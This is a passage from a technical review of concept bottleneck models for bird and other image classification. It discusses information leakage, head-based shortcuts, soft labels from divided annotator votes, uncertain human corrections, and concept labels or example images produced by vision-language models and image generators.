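A model without any hidden route can still mislead a reader if it predicts "striped wing" from the bird's head. Researchers call a concept score local if it depends on the part of the image that the concept describes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps to look for the parts of the image behind each concept prediction. The maps for wing pattern and leg colour covered the whole bird. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that models could predict whether a sparrow's bill was shorter than its head even when the bill was not visible.

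Saliency maps can be hard to interpret, so later researchers changed the images instead. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) masked parts of the birds. In two types of model, including concept embedding models, concept accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, whether the mask covered the relevant part or an irrelevant one. Under class-level labels, a cardinal with its breast covered is still labelled "red breast", so a model that recognises the species and predicts a red breast is correct by the standard it was trained on.

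Saralajew and colleagues compared an ordinary network, ResNet50, with versions of BagNet, a network that calculates each feature from only one small square of the image. Each concept took its score from the square that matched it best, so different concepts could use different squares. All of these models learned from class-level labels without any training on species. A linear classifier then predicted the species from the finished concept scores.

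| Patch available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The images were 224 pixels wide, so even the largest patch covered only about 2% of the area. Restricting concepts to this patch removed much of the class information but kept most of the concept accuracy, which suggests that the ordinary network's scores depended heavily on wider context. Some of that context is legitimate, because a few feathers don't show the shape of a wing. The researchers attribute the falling concept accuracy to patches too small to show shapes and patterns.

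The change of network also complicates the comparison, because BagNet differs from ResNet50 in more than patch size and may be worse at recognising birds. Saralajew and colleagues also did not test every combination of design choices. They therefore present the figures as evidence about how class information enters the scores, not as an exact measure of each choice's contribution.

The species accuracy of 43% is close to what the annotators' answers supported, which the researchers take as a sign that they had blocked the main ways extra information could get in. The same design reached only 25% with image-level labels. They place both figures in a band around 37.5% but don't give its width, so the agreement is loose.

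Concept scores can also gain information about species through training, even when the model lacks a wide view of the image. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised the species accuracy recoverable from its scores from 43% to 55%, but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

The strength of the network's activations is another route. A standard concept score multiplies the image's features g by the concept's weights w, which gives

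s = |w| |g| cos θ,

where |w| and |g| are the lengths of the two lists and θ is the angle between them. The angle shows how well the features match the concept, but large features can raise many scores at once, whatever the concepts are. In one CBM, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When the researchers fixed both lengths, concept accuracy barely changed (from 82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy collapsed from 39.8% to 3.4%. The lengths evidently helped the model distinguish species, although scores confined to a narrow range may also have been harder for the class predictor to learn from.

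### The head as a substitute for the rest of the bird

Small patches help locate the evidence for a concept. For each concept that was present and correctly predicted, Saralajew and colleagues found the highest-scoring patch in the 33-pixel model and checked whether its centre lay within about 34 pixels of the point marked for the relevant body part.

| Body part | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
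|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model used the head to predict head concepts, but it usually didn't use the wing or body to predict wing and body concepts. The published examples suggest that it often used the head instead. This makes sense because all photographs of a species have the same labels and the head is a good clue to the species, so the model can predict the recorded wing colour from the head even when the wing is hidden.

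The table also shows the effect of the source of the labels, since both versions of the model used the same 112 concepts and the same small patches. The success rate for heads was 4.4 times that for bodies with class-level labels, but only 1.3 times with image-level labels. The model trained on image-level labels still rarely found tails and legs, which are small and often near the edge of the bird.

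In a further test, the researchers blurred the body part each concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.437, compared with about 0.08 when they blurred a random area. Head concepts account for most of this average. Blurring the head lowered their scores by 0.755, while blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

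The concept embedding model's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of only 0.034, about twice as much as with a random blur. Yet the blurring changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A reader would then see almost the same concept scores beside a different species, with no indication of what had changed. The two models differ in their networks, their score scales and the way the images were cropped, so comparing each model's reaction with its own reaction to a random blur is safer than comparing the two models directly.

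These tests also matter for corrections. If the "curved beak" score tracks the species, a person who changes it after inspecting the beak also gives the class predictor evidence about the species that she did not intend. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections, so how often this does harm is an open question. Their results come from one dataset, and the location test covers only concepts tied to a particular body part.

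### When leakage may be harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because no list of concepts contains everything that matters for a class. For example, a model that can use only the listed concepts will identify reptiles poorly if the list lacks "scales". He calls leakage benign if the model's representation retains the useful information that the concepts leave out and keeps the information about each concept in the part that a correction changes. A person can then correct "red breast" without destroying the extra information or leaving a copy of the old answer elsewhere in the representation.

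He encourages this with a training penalty. The model repeatedly receives the correct values for all its concepts and has to predict the class from these and any other information it has stored. The penalty favors models that respond to corrections and store only information the corrections do not supply.

To test the idea, he trained models on CUB with only 22 concepts. A strict CBM with independent training reached 47.6% species accuracy. A model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed activations and the penalty reached 73.3%. It also responded well to corrections and predicted the concepts almost as well as the strict model. Its class predictor seemed to use the concepts similarly too. On average, 4.3 of a species' five largest weights were on the same concepts as in the strict model. The overlap was 4.5 between two training runs of the strict model, and 2.0 between the strict model and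 the larger model without the penalty.

This is good evidence that corrections can remain useful despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the explanation remains adequate. The five largest weights do not show how much the 500 unnamed activations contribute together, and the model gained almost 26 percentage points from having them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete concept list cannot fully explain its predictions either. But a strict model's prediction depends only on its concept scores, so a reader can at least work out why it made a mistake.

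The experiment also does not establish what the concept scores respond to. A score for "wing colour" can match the labels, and correcting it can improve the prediction, even if the model bases the score on the bird's head. Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. Saralajew and colleagues agree that extra information can be useful when concepts are missing, but want researchers to identify its source before they credit the accuracy to the concepts. Their rule seems better for explanations, because the reader otherwise cannot tell how much of the prediction the named concepts account for.

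### Ambiguity, copied labels and shortcuts

Several of these problems would remain if every bird attribute had a precise definition:

| Problem | Main cause | Would a precise definition solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators call the same belly "red" and "rufous" | Ambiguity | Yes, if they could apply an agreed cut-off consistently |
| A brown female cardinal has the label "red" | Copying the majority label | No |
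| A hidden tail has the label "striped" | Copying, or an unclear question about whether hidden parts count | Only if the question was unclear |
| The score for wing colour depends on the head | A shortcut, which copied labels encourage | No |
| The class predictor uses information outside the concept scores | The model's design | No |

Votes on an attribute may be divided because annotators use a word differently, because the birds themselves differ, or because some photographs hide the relevant part. The class-level label copied to each image does not show why the vote was divided. The 82% agreement rate also combines these causes, so it cannot be used to estimate how ambiguous the attributes are.

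Comparing the two sets of labels gives the clearest evidence about copying. The words, photographs and annotators were the same in both, but the model relied less on the head when each photograph kept its own labels. Ambiguous words alone could not have caused that difference. They may have limited the improvement, though, because the image-level labels contain all the disagreements that the vote had removed.

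Koh and colleagues demonstrated a different shortcut, the background. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto one type of scene for training, then swapped the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds and the CBMs between 48% and 50%. The CBMs' concept error was about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs. Neither the birds nor the meanings of the words had changed, so the background was probably misleading the models. The CBMs may have made fewer errors than the ordinary network because species with different backgrounds share many concepts, which makes the background a poor guide to any one concept.

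Leakage also occurs without copying. Saralajew and colleagues found the largest difference between predictions and visible scores when the concept embedding model used image-level labels. Leakage also occurred with artificial data whose concepts were uninformative, even though no one had to make visual judgments such as whether a belly was red. Better labels alone would therefore not make the concept scores fully account for the prediction.

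To isolate the effect of ambiguity, a researcher would have to train the same model separately on each of several annotators' labels. CUB has only one answer per photograph, so it does not allow this. A later relabelling called CUB-S records annotators' uncertainty, but this is only part of the missing information. Skirzyński and colleagues instead use computer-drawn robots whose features are known exactly. A researcher can add labelling errors, remove concepts, or replace "pointy feet" with five more specific shapes, and observe the effect of each change separately. But the program determines which feet are pointy, so researchers cannot use the robots to study what happens when people disagree about a borderline foot.

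## Labels and corrections that keep human uncertainty

When three of five annotators say a concept is present in an image, a majority vote gives the image the same label as if all five had said so. A soft label of 0.6 records the split. Researchers can train a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on soft labels, and a person who later corrects the model can enter a soft value instead of yes or no.

### Training on the votes

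Suppose that three of five annotators call a blotchy tabby striped and two do not. During training, a loss function measures how far the model's prediction is from the label, and the model's weights change to reduce the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

H(p, q) = −Σ p_c log q_c,

where p_c is the label's probability for answer c and q_c is the model's. If q is the model's probability for "striped", the loss for the tabby's soft label is

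−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

The slope of this loss curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the vote share. With the majority label, the loss is −log q, which keeps falling until q reaches 1.

| Model's prediction | Loss with the vote share | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
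| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

The loss in the middle column never falls below 0.67, the entropy of the votes, which measures how divided they are. The rest of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the votes.

A model can still learn the annotators' uncertainty from yes-or-no answers. If it receives one randomly chosen annotator's answer each time it sees the tabby, it gets "yes" 60% of the time, and its average loss is again lowest when it predicts 0.6. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, trained image classifiers this way and got about the same results as with the combined votes.

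### Is a divided vote the right target?

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators persistently disagree for good reasons, a model should learn the distribution of their answers. On this view, the votes are not noisy measurements of one hidden true label, and a model that is certain about the tabby misrepresents it.

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on two text datasets and 1,103 of the small photographs for which Peterson and colleagues had collected about 50 votes each. On the photographs, accuracy was nearly the same (78.1% with soft labels and 78.5% with majority labels), but soft labels reduced the KL divergence from people's votes by 32%, from 0.596 to 0.406. The model's uncertainty also followed people's disagreement more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.35. The published values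 for the text datasets give smaller reductions in KL divergence, 13% and 16%, so the 32% that Singh and colleagues report as the average over all three datasets is the figure for the photographs alone.

The experiment shows that a model can learn where people disagree without losing accuracy. But the model was tested against the same kind of votes it learned from, so the result can't establish that those votes are the right target.

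Vote shares can misrepresent how ambiguous an image is, partly because some annotators are careless. If 10% of workers click at random on a plainly striped zebra, about 95% of the votes will be "striped", and the soft label will train the model to be slightly unsure about a clear case. Vote shares are also unreliable when there are few votes. If exactly half of all possible annotators would call the tabby striped, a group of five will still split four to one or agree completely 37.5% of the time.

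To remove careless workers without removing honest disagreement, Collins and colleagues excluded people who repeatedly gave impossible answers, such as a probability above 100% or a "most likely" category that they had also marked as definitely wrong. They never excluded anyone for low accuracy alone, because that would have assumed the existing labels were right.

A vote share is also not a degree of membership, and it can miss doubt that all annotators share. If every annotator is 51% sure that a vehicle is a truck and 49% sure that it is a car, they will all vote "truck", and the soft label for "truck" will be 1. To record such doubt, Collins and colleagues asked 248 online workers for the most likely category and its probability, an optional second choice with its probability, and any categories they could rule out. Models trained on about six of these answers per image did roughly as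 well as models trained on 51 ordinary votes per image, although each answer took much longer to collect. The workers also had to consider how 100 other people would respond, so their probabilities may reflect both their own doubt and the disagreement they expected among others.

### Correcting a model with uncertain answers

Researchers who tested interventions on CBMs usually simulated a person who was always right and certain. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when the person is unsure, using both ordinary CBMs and concept embedding models.

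Their first dataset, UMNIST, was artificial. Each example contained ten images of a handwritten zero or one. The concepts were whether each digit was a one, and the task was to count the ones. To add uncertainty, they blended each digit with an example of the other digit and used the proportion of the one as the concept label, so an image that was 70% zero and 30% one had the label 0.3. A setting δ controlled the blending. The label for a zero was a random number between 0 and δ, and the label for a one was a random number between 1 − δ and 1. At δ = 0 no digits were blended, and at δ = 1 the label no longer depended on the original digit.

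When models had been trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty, uncertain corrections were noticeably less effective, even at a low δ. The loss was especially sharp for concept embedding models at δ = 0.6. In a version with only half of the concepts, correcting an ordinary CBM lowered its accuracy, and uncertainty lowered it further.

Models trained on uncertain labels (δ = 0.2 or 0.4) handled corrections at δ = 0.4 and 0.6 better than models trained on certain labels, but training with too much uncertainty did harm. UMNIST is an easy case in one respect, because its labels give the exact amount of the other digit in each image, and people cannot report their doubts so precisely.

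Part of the problem is that an ordinary intervention replaces the model's probability with the person's instead of combining the two. Suppose a model gives "has a red breast" a probability of 0.9, and a birdwatcher looking at a photograph taken at dusk enters 0.6. Both probabilities favor red. If their evidence is independent and red and not red were equally likely beforehand, multiplying the odds, 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, gives 13.5 to 1, or about 93%. The intervention instead lowers the probability to 0.6, leaving the class predictor with weaker evidence for a cardinal than before. Collins and colleagues leave open when a model should accept a person's answer as the truth.

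They also tested the "uncertain" labels in CheXpert, the chest x-ray dataset. When they entered 0 for these labels during interventions, the model could not distinguish an uncertain finding from an absent one. Values above 0 made the interventions more effective. The value used for these labels during training made little difference, partly because only 5% of the labels were uncertain.

### What does "probably" mean?

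The original CUB annotators marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", but a CBM needs a number. Collins and colleagues tried several numbers for "probably" and found that the choice could greatly change the model's accuracy after corrections.

The word also doesn't show which options an annotator was unsure about. Someone who says that a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may be certain that it is not rounded and hesitate only between "dagger" and "pointed". Collins and colleagues call this narrow uncertainty, and uncertainty about all the options broad. If "probably" means 0.7, the same answer could become either of these corrections:

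| Beak shape | Narrow uncertainty | Broad uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Dagger | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Pointed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0.3 |
| Hooked | 0 | 0.3 |

Assuming broad uncertainty could make interventions much less effective, probably because it treated annotators as less sure than they were.

Corrections worked much better when the researchers averaged people's answers for each species instead of using one person's answers for each photograph. Like class-level labels, these averages give each species its own pattern of values, so part of the improvement may have come from revealing the species in the photograph.

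One can also give a model the annotators' certainty words without converting them to numbers. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave language models lists of attributes from CUB and asked them to choose among seven to nine bird species. Adding these words raised the models' scores by 2 to 8 percentage points on a measure that gives each species equal weight. The gain was at most about 2 points for models that could also see the photograph. The annotators' certainty was almost useless, though, for predicting which of two models' final answers would be correct.

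### CUB-S

To study people's uncertainty in more detail, Collins and colleagues created CUB-S, a partial relabelling of CUB. Eighty-nine online workers each described two photographs. For each of 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or tail shape, they selected the plausible options and dragged a bar to set a probability for each. This gave 4,984 soft annotations. The researchers' models had misidentified about half of the photographs.

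The most common values were 0% and 100%. Many others were 50%, where the bar started, so a recorded 50% could be a careful judgment or a bar that nobody had moved. When several people described the same photograph, their answers varied considerably, especially for wing shape and wing pattern. People rarely chose "buff", a pale yellowish brown, even for birds that it described well.

Collins and colleagues then checked whether the workers were well calibrated. A well-calibrated person who enters 70% for many different answers is right about 70% of the time. Most workers were reasonably well calibrated, although the many correct zeros for rare colours such as purple made their calibration look better than it was. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, people set low probabilities too low and high probabilities too high. The researchers suggest that people saved effort by leaving out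 unlikely options and rounding likely ones up to 100%.

This check treated the original CUB answers, averaged over each species, as correct, so someone who accurately described a brown female cardinal could count as overconfident. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that these answers are not definitive and that some apparent errors reflect the extra detail in the new labels. But they also found real mistakes when they looked through the photographs.

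They used the new annotations to correct concept embedding models and compared two ways of choosing the next concept to correct: random selection and a method called Skyline. Skyline had access to the correct species and the person's answers, so it could try every remaining correction and choose the most helpful one. It can't be used in practice, but it shows how much the answers could help. Accuracy rose quickly at first, then fell as only unhelpful answers remained, some of which changed a correct prediction into a wrong one. The colour of the bird's upper parts was among the concepts that Skyline tended to leave until last. Training on uncertain labels from the original CUB reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

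### How bottleneck models represent doubt

A model's uncertainty about a concept can differ from its annotators' uncertainty. An ordinary CBM shows this uncertainty only as a concept score near 0.5, which could mean that a cat's stripes are faint, that its flank is out of view, or that the model was trained on few similar cats.

A probabilistic CBM, which Eunji Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents each concept as a spread of possible values instead of a single point, and uses this spread when predicting the class. A wider spread means more uncertainty. According to Chatterjee and colleagues' summary, uncertainty increases when something covers the relevant part of the image, and the model predicts concepts less accurately when their uncertainty is higher. The uncertainty is therefore useful for choosing which concepts to correct. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept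 Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) shows example images in which a probabilistic CBM often assigned low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts. The two findings are compatible, though the second rests only on examples. A model trained only on firm yes-or-no labels may assign high uncertainty to a covered tail and low uncertainty to a faint pattern.

Another design measures doubt by comparing an image with an ideal member of each class. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, give each class a list of concepts that should be present or absent. Suppose that a cardinal should have a red breast and a crest but not a long bill, and that the model scores these concepts at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The distance from the ideal cardinal is

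|0.9 − 1| + |0.5 − 1| + |0.2 − 0| = 0.8.

The model can return every species within a chosen distance, or reject the image if no species is that close. A reader can see that the crest contributes most of the distance, but not whether the crest is small, hidden or hard for the model to detect. A brown female cardinal would also be far from the ideal, even if the model detected all her features correctly.

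Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the returned classes should include the correct one for at least 95% of images, provided that new images resemble those used to set the cut-off. On CUB, the model rejected 53.3% of the photographs, so this guarantee must have failed there. The reported 95% accuracy evidently applies only to the photographs that the model did not reject.

Training several models and comparing their predictions gives better evidence of model uncertainty. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, that the model misidentified. Five concept detectors gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average of 0.52 would suggest a borderline shade of grey, but two of the probabilities were close to 0 and two were close to 1. Across CUB, the detectors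 disagreed little about individual concepts, but these small differences added up to much larger disagreement about the species. Predictions with more disagreement were also more likely to be wrong.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) separate the model's uncertainty from ambiguity in the image. They measure the model's uncertainty by how much several predictors of the same concept disagree, and they train a separate output to predict how much annotators disagree. They recommend collecting more data when the predictors disagree, asking a person when annotators are likely to disagree, and having the model give no answer when both happen. In their tests, disagreement between predictors was associated with mistakes, and the predicted annotator disagreement closely followed the actual disagreement.

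This is a useful distinction, but it doesn't separate a vague concept from a hidden part, because annotators may disagree about both:

| Reason for doubt | Do annotators disagree? | Do separately trained models disagree? | Would a better photograph help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stripes are faint | Yes | Possibly | No |
| The flank is hidden | Yes, if they have to guess | Possibly | Yes |
| The model has seen few similar cats | No | Probably | Not necessarily |

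The right response differs too. For the hidden flank, one needs another photograph or a "not visible" option for annotators. Asking one more person about the faint stripes would only reveal where that person draws the line. (A related problem arises when language models supply the concept labels, whose uncertainty Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to measure.)

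### Random errors in concept labels

Park and colleagues, whose work on annotation errors came up earlier, added random mistakes to labels that they treated as correct. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, trained CBMs on the result, and measured the damage on CUB:

| Share of labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every concept |
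|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Wrong concept labels caused nearly all of this damage. Flipping the species labels as well made little difference. With 40% of the labels flipped, even a person who corrected every concept perfectly could not make the model as accurate as one trained on clean labels was without any corrections.

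The errors were spread evenly over the concepts, but the loss of accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of them, which each lost more than the average. At 20% noise, the models predicted these vulnerable concepts correctly 66.5% of the time and the others 99.0% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all vulnerable ones.

Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous, but their experiment does not test this, since it flips labels at random, whatever the words mean. They also suggest that rare concepts are more vulnerable, which follows from arithmetic. If 50 of 1,000 birds have a concept, flipping 20% of the labels leaves 40 correct positives and adds 190 false ones, so only 17% of the positives are right. If 500 birds have it, 80% of the positives are still right. Rarity can therefore make a concept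 vulnerable even if its meaning is clear.

Two remedies target the vulnerable concepts. The first is a training method that searches for weights that can change slightly with little increase in the loss. It raised species accuracy at 20% noise from 50.4% to 54.2%. The second is to correct the most uncertain concepts first, meaning those whose scores are closest to 0.5. At the same noise level, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five random ones.

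In this simulation, the person always knew the right answer. When concepts are ambiguous, the model may be most uncertain about the cases that people are also unsure about. Collins and colleagues warn that such a concept is a poor choice for correction, so a method that works well against random mistakes may select concepts that people can do little to correct.

### Which ambiguities a soft label can represent

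Suppose that 60% of annotators say "yes" in each of three cases. Training on the vote share leads a model to predict 0.6 for all of them, but the number is informative in only one:

| Question | Why people disagree | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Is this blotchy tabby striped? | Vagueness: they have different cut-offs | None needed, unless the task requires a fixed cut-off |
| Does this photograph of a hospital show a wing? | Polysemy: some think of buildings and others of birds | Does it show a bird's wing? Does it show a wing of a building? |
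| Is this wide vessel a cup? | Context dependence: some imagine coffee in it and others mashed potato | Would you call it a cup if it held coffee? |

For the tabby, 0.6 usefully records that the case is borderline and that slightly more people would accept it than reject it.

For the hospital, 0.6 is the share of annotators who happened to think of buildings. A different group could produce 0.2 for the same photograph, even though everyone agrees on what it shows.

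People first need a clearer question about the vessel, such as what they would call it if it held coffee. They may still disagree if the vessel is wide enough. This remaining disagreement is vagueness, so the vessel may also need a soft label.

A vote share also does not show whether annotators differ in their cut-offs or in their criteria, so it is safer to store each person's answers. The original CUB labels do not record who gave which answer. CUB-S records this, but each worker described only two photographs, too few to show whether workers consistently used different criteria.

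## Concepts supplied or discovered by models

Concept labels are expensive to collect, and people disagree about them. Many recent methods therefore replace human annotators with a model that proposes concepts, labels images, generates example images or finds concepts inside the network being explained. A single model can apply the same rule to every image, which removes the disagreement between annotators from the labels. However, the concept's name remains as ambiguous as before, and the model's rule for applying it may differ from the reader's.

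### Letting models propose and label concepts

In one common design, a researcher asks a language model to list the features of each class, such as goldfish. A vision-language model, trained on images together with text, then predicts which of these features appear in each photograph. These predictions replace human labels in training a concept bottleneck model (CBM).

Some of the proposed concepts are plainly unsuitable. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) list examples from published bird models, including "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". To study the labelling separately from the choice of concepts, they gave every model the concept list that the human annotators had used.

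They compared three vision-language models with the human labels. CLIP measures how similar an image is to a piece of text, Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. Precision measures how many of a model's labels the human labels confirm, and recall measures how many of the human labels the model reproduces:

| Precision / recall | Computer-drawn shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
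|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Agreement was lowest for the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn shapes look too unlike the photographs the models had learned from. The wording of the concepts may also have lowered agreement. The 42 concepts for these pictures include ten colour names, among them "lime" and "azure", and eight sizes from "miniscule" to "enormous". When the drawing program gives an object the fifth of these sizes, neither a model nor a human annotator who sees only that picture can know whether to call it "slightly big" or "big".

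The concepts for faces include "attractive", "young" and "big nose". When LLaVA's label for "big nose" differs from a person's, neither label is clearly wrong.

The high agreement on birds calls for more caution than the low agreement on shapes. The prompt for LLaVA began with the image's class, so LLaVA could answer from the species name without using the image. Grounding DINO's labels may also have benefited from class information. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined VLG-CBM, the model that Debole and colleagues used to test Grounding DINO's labels. In its original form, VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes beforehand and checks for it only in images of those classes, so a positive label nearly reveals the class. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with nonsense such as "bird pizza",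 the model still identified species about as well as an ordinary network, and it needed only one or two concepts per prediction.

Debole and colleagues also trained CBMs on the models' labels. For celebrity faces, where the task was to predict gender, every CBM had an F1 score (a measure of correct predictions, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.95. Yet their concept scores matched the human labels much less well than those of a CBM trained on human labels, with AUCs of 0.32 to 0.51 compared with 0.75. Scores unrelated to the concept should give an AUC of about 0.5, so values as low as 0.32 are odd, and the ranking of the models is safer to rely on than the values themselves.

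The CBM trained on LLaVA's answers also had the most leakage on faces, meaning that its concept scores contained class information beyond the named concepts. Its leakage was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the CBM trained on human labels. The published template suggests that the prompt stated the person's gender. If so, the high leakage is unsurprising, because LLaVA could use the gender to guess who has a goatee or wears lipstick.

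### A guarantee about labels

Li and Huai provide a statistical guarantee for labels of this kind. A language model generates concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO searches for them in each image and assigns a confidence score. The method keeps a concept if its score is at least 1 − λ, and uses a separate set of N calibration images to choose λ.

Three losses determine the choice. One is high if the kept concepts do not resemble the image much more than other classes' concepts do. Another is high if they leave out much of what the language model proposed for the class, and the last is high if they are too similar to one another. For each loss, Li and Huai set a limit α and find the smallest λ for which the average loss on the calibration images is at most

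α − (1 − α)/N.

They then use the largest of the three values of λ. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the expected value of each loss on a new image is at most α.

This sounds like a guarantee that the labels are right, but none of the losses measures that. The loss for resemblance, for example, is

1 − (total similarity of the kept concepts to the image) / (total similarity of the other classes' concepts to the image).

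Suppose a bird has two kept concepts with similarities of 1.2 and 1.3, and the similarities of the other classes' concepts add up to 10. The loss is 1 − 2.5/10 = 0.75. If Grounding DINO wrongly reports "yellow eyes", with a similarity of 1.1, keeping this false label lowers the loss to 1 − 3.6/10 = 0.64, below Li and Huai's limit of 0.7. Adding a concept never raises the other two losses either. Only Grounding DINO's confidence keeps false labels out, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether that confidence is justified.

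The method improved species accuracy on the bird photographs slightly, from 74.4% for VLG-CBM to 75.5%. Li and Huai report no comparison with human concept labels, so the experiment does not show whether the accepted labels fit the words any better.

Another solution is to bring the annotator back for a few images. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, have an expert label a small part of the dataset and spread these labels to the remaining images. Their method places all the images in CLIP's or a similar model's space of activations. If two images lie a distance d apart, the label of one influences the prediction for the other in proportion to

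exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where ρ sets how far the influence reaches. This works much like exemplar theory, in which people compare each new thing with the cases they remember. With labels for as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than those based on a vision-language model alone.

The expert's few decisions then strongly influence the remaining labels. If the expert labels 1% of a collection of 5,000 photographs, perhaps two of those 50 show a blotchy tabby. If the expert calls both striped, the method will tend to call all similar cats striped. The labels may match the expert's usage closely, but they won't show that another expert would have classified some of the cats differently.

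### Letting a generator draw the examples

An analyst who wants a concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped" needs example images rather than labels for a whole dataset, and an image generator can produce hundreds in minutes. Astolfi and colleagues tested how well generated images work for 41 concepts: 13 textures, 10 materials, 10 categories from a standard photograph collection and 8 concepts from search engines. They produced 200 images per concept with each of three generators, Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1. They then used the real and the generated images to calculate CAVs in the last two convolutional layers of four image classifiers.

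The average cosine similarity between the real and generated CAVs was 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. The averages hide large differences between words and between generators:

| Concept | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Cloister | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Chequered | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Cast iron | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

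Ambiguity does not explain all of this. Programs learned "chequered" fairly easily from human labels, yet Flux's images gave a CAV quite unlike the one from real images. Flux presumably added other features to its images, such as a typical object, colour or style.

Even the averages of 0.54 to 0.59 may overstate the similarity between the real and generated CAVs, because both used the same negative images. For example, if the real examples lie at (1, 0, 0), the generated ones at (0, 1, 0) and the negatives at (0, 0, 1), the real and generated examples have a cosine similarity of 0. But subtracting the negatives gives the CAVs (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.5. Comparing the real CAV for one word with the generated CAV for an unrelated word would show how much of the measured similarity comes from the negatives.

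Generated images of a concept also resembled one another more than real ones did. The average CLIP similarity within a concept, where 1 means identical, was 0.74 for real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. CAVs from two batches of generated images were more alike than CAVs from two batches of real photographs at every batch size. CAVs from generated images would therefore do better on a repeatability check, even though the real photographs cover the concept better.

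This uniformity suggests that when a prompt contains only an ambiguous word and some general instructions, the generator determines which sense of the word the images show and how strongly they show it. If it draws bold, regular stripes every time, the CAV is computed only from clear cases, and no one has decided whether a blotchy tabby counts as striped. When human annotators disagree about such a case, their split vote at least shows that it needed a decision.

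Using generated examples instead of real ones also changed the explanations. Astolfi and colleagues measured each concept's importance for a related class, such as "dotted" for dalmatians, and found that the scores differed by about 0.04 on average. For comparison, they used GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from the class photographs, which lowered the score by an average of 0.031 with real examples and 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. Switching from real to generated examples thus changed the score by about as much as removing the concept from the photographs, though the 0.04 figure ignores the sign of each difference and the others do not.

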